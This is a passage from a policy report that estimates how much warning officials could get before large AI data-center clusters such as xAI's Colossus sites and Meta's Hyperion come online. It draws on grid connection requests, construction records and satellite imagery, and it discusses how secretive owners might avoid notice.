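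| First power and source | By August 2024; old factory substation and gas turbines | By October 2025; gas turbines | September 2025; grid, through an existing substation | Missing | Missing |
| First working cluster | August 11, 2024 | October 19, 2025 | September 26, 2025 | June 23, 2025 | January 2028 (forecast) |
| Warning from request or filing | 1 to 5 months | At least 5.5 months | 8 to 9 months | Missing | 48 months |
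| Warning from public knowledge | 2 months | 5.5 months | Missing | Missing | 37 months |
| Warning from ground-breaking | 3.5 months | 7.5 months | 16 months | 16.5 months | 36 months |
| Last date to begin a six-month response | February 11, 2024 | April 19, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | December 23, 2024 | July 2027 |

For Colossus 1, officials would have had to begin a month before the chamber's head first spoke to Musk, so no record of the project, including the utility's files, could have given them enough time. *The Factory That Changed Everything* claims that a private dataset of land records, company filings and permits detected the project on December 1, 2023, eight months before the first chips were running. That date is also three months before the pitch to Musk. If the signal was real, it was probably about the property, and nobody could have known then that the property would hold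 an AI cluster.

For Colossus 2, the deadline fell seven weeks after land clearing began and two weeks before MLGW's public update. A monitor already watching xAI's property purchases might have met it, but the seven-week margin is smaller than some of Epoch AI's corrections at Abilene.

Abilene and New Carlisle left about ten months to spare after ground-breaking, so a satellite image alone could have given enough warning if someone had understood what it showed. Hyperion leaves years to spare, and it is the campus that most closely follows the ordinary sequence, in which a developer goes to the utility, the utility plans new supply, and the computers come online only once that supply is ready.

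### Four typical cases

Few developers resemble xAI or Meta, so simpler cases are also useful. In each, the developer files the load request in month 0 and officials need six months to respond. As before, the usable warning is the time from recognition to a working cluster, and the margin is that time minus the six-month response.

With firm service, power arrives in month 48 and installation takes two more months, so the cluster starts in month 50. The monitor recognizes it in month 18. With flexible service, power arrives in month 15, the cluster starts in month 17, and the monitor recognizes it in month 6.

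The third developer builds its own power plant and requests a grid connection only after construction has begun. Suppose the build takes 13 months, the average for sites with their own power, and the request comes five months into it. Counting from the request, the cluster starts in month 8 and the monitor recognizes it in month 4. The fourth developer takes over a site that already has enough power and files no request.

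Some of these assumptions can be replaced with dates from actual sites. The table shows both versions.

| Case | Cluster starts (month) | Recognized (month) | Usable warning | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm service, assumed | 50 | 18 | 32 | 26 |
| Firm service, Hyperion's dates | 48 | 11 | 37 | 31 |
| Flexible service, assumed | 17 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Flexible service, timing of Colossus 1's 150 MW connection | 12 to 16 | 6 | 6 to 10 | 0 to 4 |
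| On-site generation, assumed | 8 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| On-site generation, Colossus 1's dates | 5 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Already powered, grid records only | No request | At the start, at best | None | −6 |
| Already powered, Denton's construction record | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

Hyperion's dates and JLL's average wait of more than four years support the firm-service assumptions fairly well. The recognition month has weaker support. Hyperion became public 11 months after Meta contacted the utility because Meta chose to announce it then, and a different owner might have waited longer.

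The best available evidence on flexible service comes from Colossus 1. xAI asked for firm power, but TVA attached conditions to its approval. Louisville Public Media (2024) reports that xAI committed to install large batteries and to be able to cut its demand within 30 minutes of a request. MLGW expects these cuts to last two to four hours and happen only a few times a year. The connection took between 10 and 14 months, depending on when xAI filed the request, and xAI paid for the new substation. If xAI had waited for the connection before starting the chips, they would have started in about month 12 to 16. That is slightly sooner than the assumed case and cuts the margin to four months or less.

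xAI's connection is a completed project, while the 12 to 18 months for SPP's flexible service is a planning estimate. The xAI case suggests that a determined customer can sometimes get connected slightly sooner than that estimate, but it is weak evidence because it is a single connection and xAI is unusually quick and rich.

For on-site generation, Colossus 1's dates give less warning than the assumed case, which is closer to an average builder. The count starts at the pitch to Musk because the date of the actual request is missing. If the request came later, the warning was even shorter.

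At Denton, a converted cryptocurrency mine, a state construction record was filed seven months before the first AI chips were running. A monitor who recognized the site on the day of the filing would have had one month to spare, but this warning would have come from the construction record rather than a grid connection request.

### Which input changes the result most

The next table starts with the assumed firm and flexible cases and changes one input at a time. It assumes the building could be ready by month 24 in the firm case and month 13 in the flexible case. The ranges come from the estimates and cases already discussed. The longest wait, 84 months, is for Northern Virginia.

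| Input changed | Firm service: range tried | Margin (months) | Flexible service: range tried | Margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26 | | 5 |
| Time to power | 24 to 84 months | 2 to 62 | 12 to 18 months | 3 to 8 |
| Recognition | Month 3 to month 29 | 41 to 15 | Month 3 to month 12 | 8 to −1 |
| Building ready | Month 13 to month 36 | 26 throughout | Month 8 to month 25 | 5 to 15 |
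| Installation | 1 to 4 months | 25 to 28 | 1 to 4 months | 4 to 7 |
| Response time | 2 weeks to 12 months | 31.5 to 20 | 2 weeks to 12 months | 10.5 to −1 |

With firm service, time to power matters most by far. Cutting it from 48 months to 24 removes almost the entire margin. Faster construction makes no difference, because the finished building would still lack electricity.

A developer can make the same cut without the utility's help. If gas turbines are ready when the building is, the cluster starts in month 26 and the margin falls from 26 months to two. A monitor who has time to check only one thing about an ordinary request should therefore check whether the site could get power from another source.

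With flexible service, the wait for power is already short, so whether officials have enough time depends more on how quickly they recognize the site and respond. They run out of time if they recognize it in month 12, when the developer signs the connection agreement in the earlier example of a fast project. They also run out if they recognize it in month 6 but take a year to respond. Either delay adds six months, which is more than the margin.

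A slow builder can add as much as ten months of warning in the flexible case, because construction then takes longer than the grid connection. A monitor can't count on a builder being slow, though. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to a working cluster in under eight months, and SemiAnalysis credits xAI with building in six months what took 15 months at Abilene.

These results depend partly on the ranges. If waits of seven years are rare, time to power matters less as a source of extra warning than the table suggests. The direction of the errors is more reliable. A month's delay in recognition always shortens the warning by a month, while a month saved in construction shortens it only if the building would have finished last.

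By the same arithmetic, if a response takes six months, the monitor must recognize the site by month 44 in the firm case, month 11 in the flexible case and month 2 in the on-site case. The on-site deadline leaves less time than some outsiders wait for a quarterly utility report.

### Sites whose owners want no publicity

The five campuses are a biased sample because they are among the best documented in the world. Epoch AI finds candidate sites from public sources such as announcements and news, so it is more likely to miss a site whose owner avoids publicity. In late 2025, its map covered only about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The sites with the rest aren't necessarily secret, but their warning times could be quite different.

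Much of the evidence in the table comes from publicity. MLGW issued fact sheets about Colossus 1 after a public outcry. Environmental groups wrote to TVA, and an aerial survey in spring 2025 found 35 gas turbines at the site, according to the Federation of American Scientists. People looked into the site because Musk was involved and the turbines were near their homes. A little-known company leasing the same factory might not have attracted reporters or an aerial survey.

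Even these companies kept their plans quiet for a while. Meta's name did not become public until 11 months after it contacted Entergy. In early 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had quietly bought another 1,400 acres next to Hyperion, one of the most closely watched construction sites in the country. When reporters requested MLGW's contracts with xAI, the utility refused because the reporters were not citizens of Tennessee.

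An owner who wanted to avoid notice could also choose a less visible design. At Colossus 1, xAI could have stopped at the 50 MW available from the old substation, which is enough for about 38,000 H100s. MLGW could have approved that load without a federal vote by TVA's board, and xAI would have needed no new substation and had little need for a row of turbines. MLGW would still have had a record, since it requires an engineering study for any new load of 5 MW or more, but outsiders could not have read it.

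Satellite images only partly make up for the missing publicity. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its developer's announcements. Two fenced construction yards beside a housing development were visible on May 3, 2024, more than five months before the developer announced the project. But the yards would not have stood out at the time, and the analyst who looked back through the old images already knew where the data center was. The Federation considers satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

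Secrecy can also slow a builder down. xAI and Meta can buy generators and chips in bulk, hire large crews and pay extra to save a month, all of which attracts attention. A hidden project might have to buy through intermediaries and use fewer contractors, which would slow construction. A monitor may therefore recognize a hidden site later than the famous campuses suggest, but the site may also take longer to build.

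The first of these errors is probably larger. If a quiet owner took twice as long as xAI did at Colossus 2 to go from land clearing to a working cluster, the build would last about 15 months. A monitor who recognized the site only when the racks arrived, three months before the build ended, would still have half the six months needed to respond. Legal access to utility files would help, because the monitor would not depend on an announcement. But if the government is hiding the cluster and controls the utility, inspectors might never see the real file.
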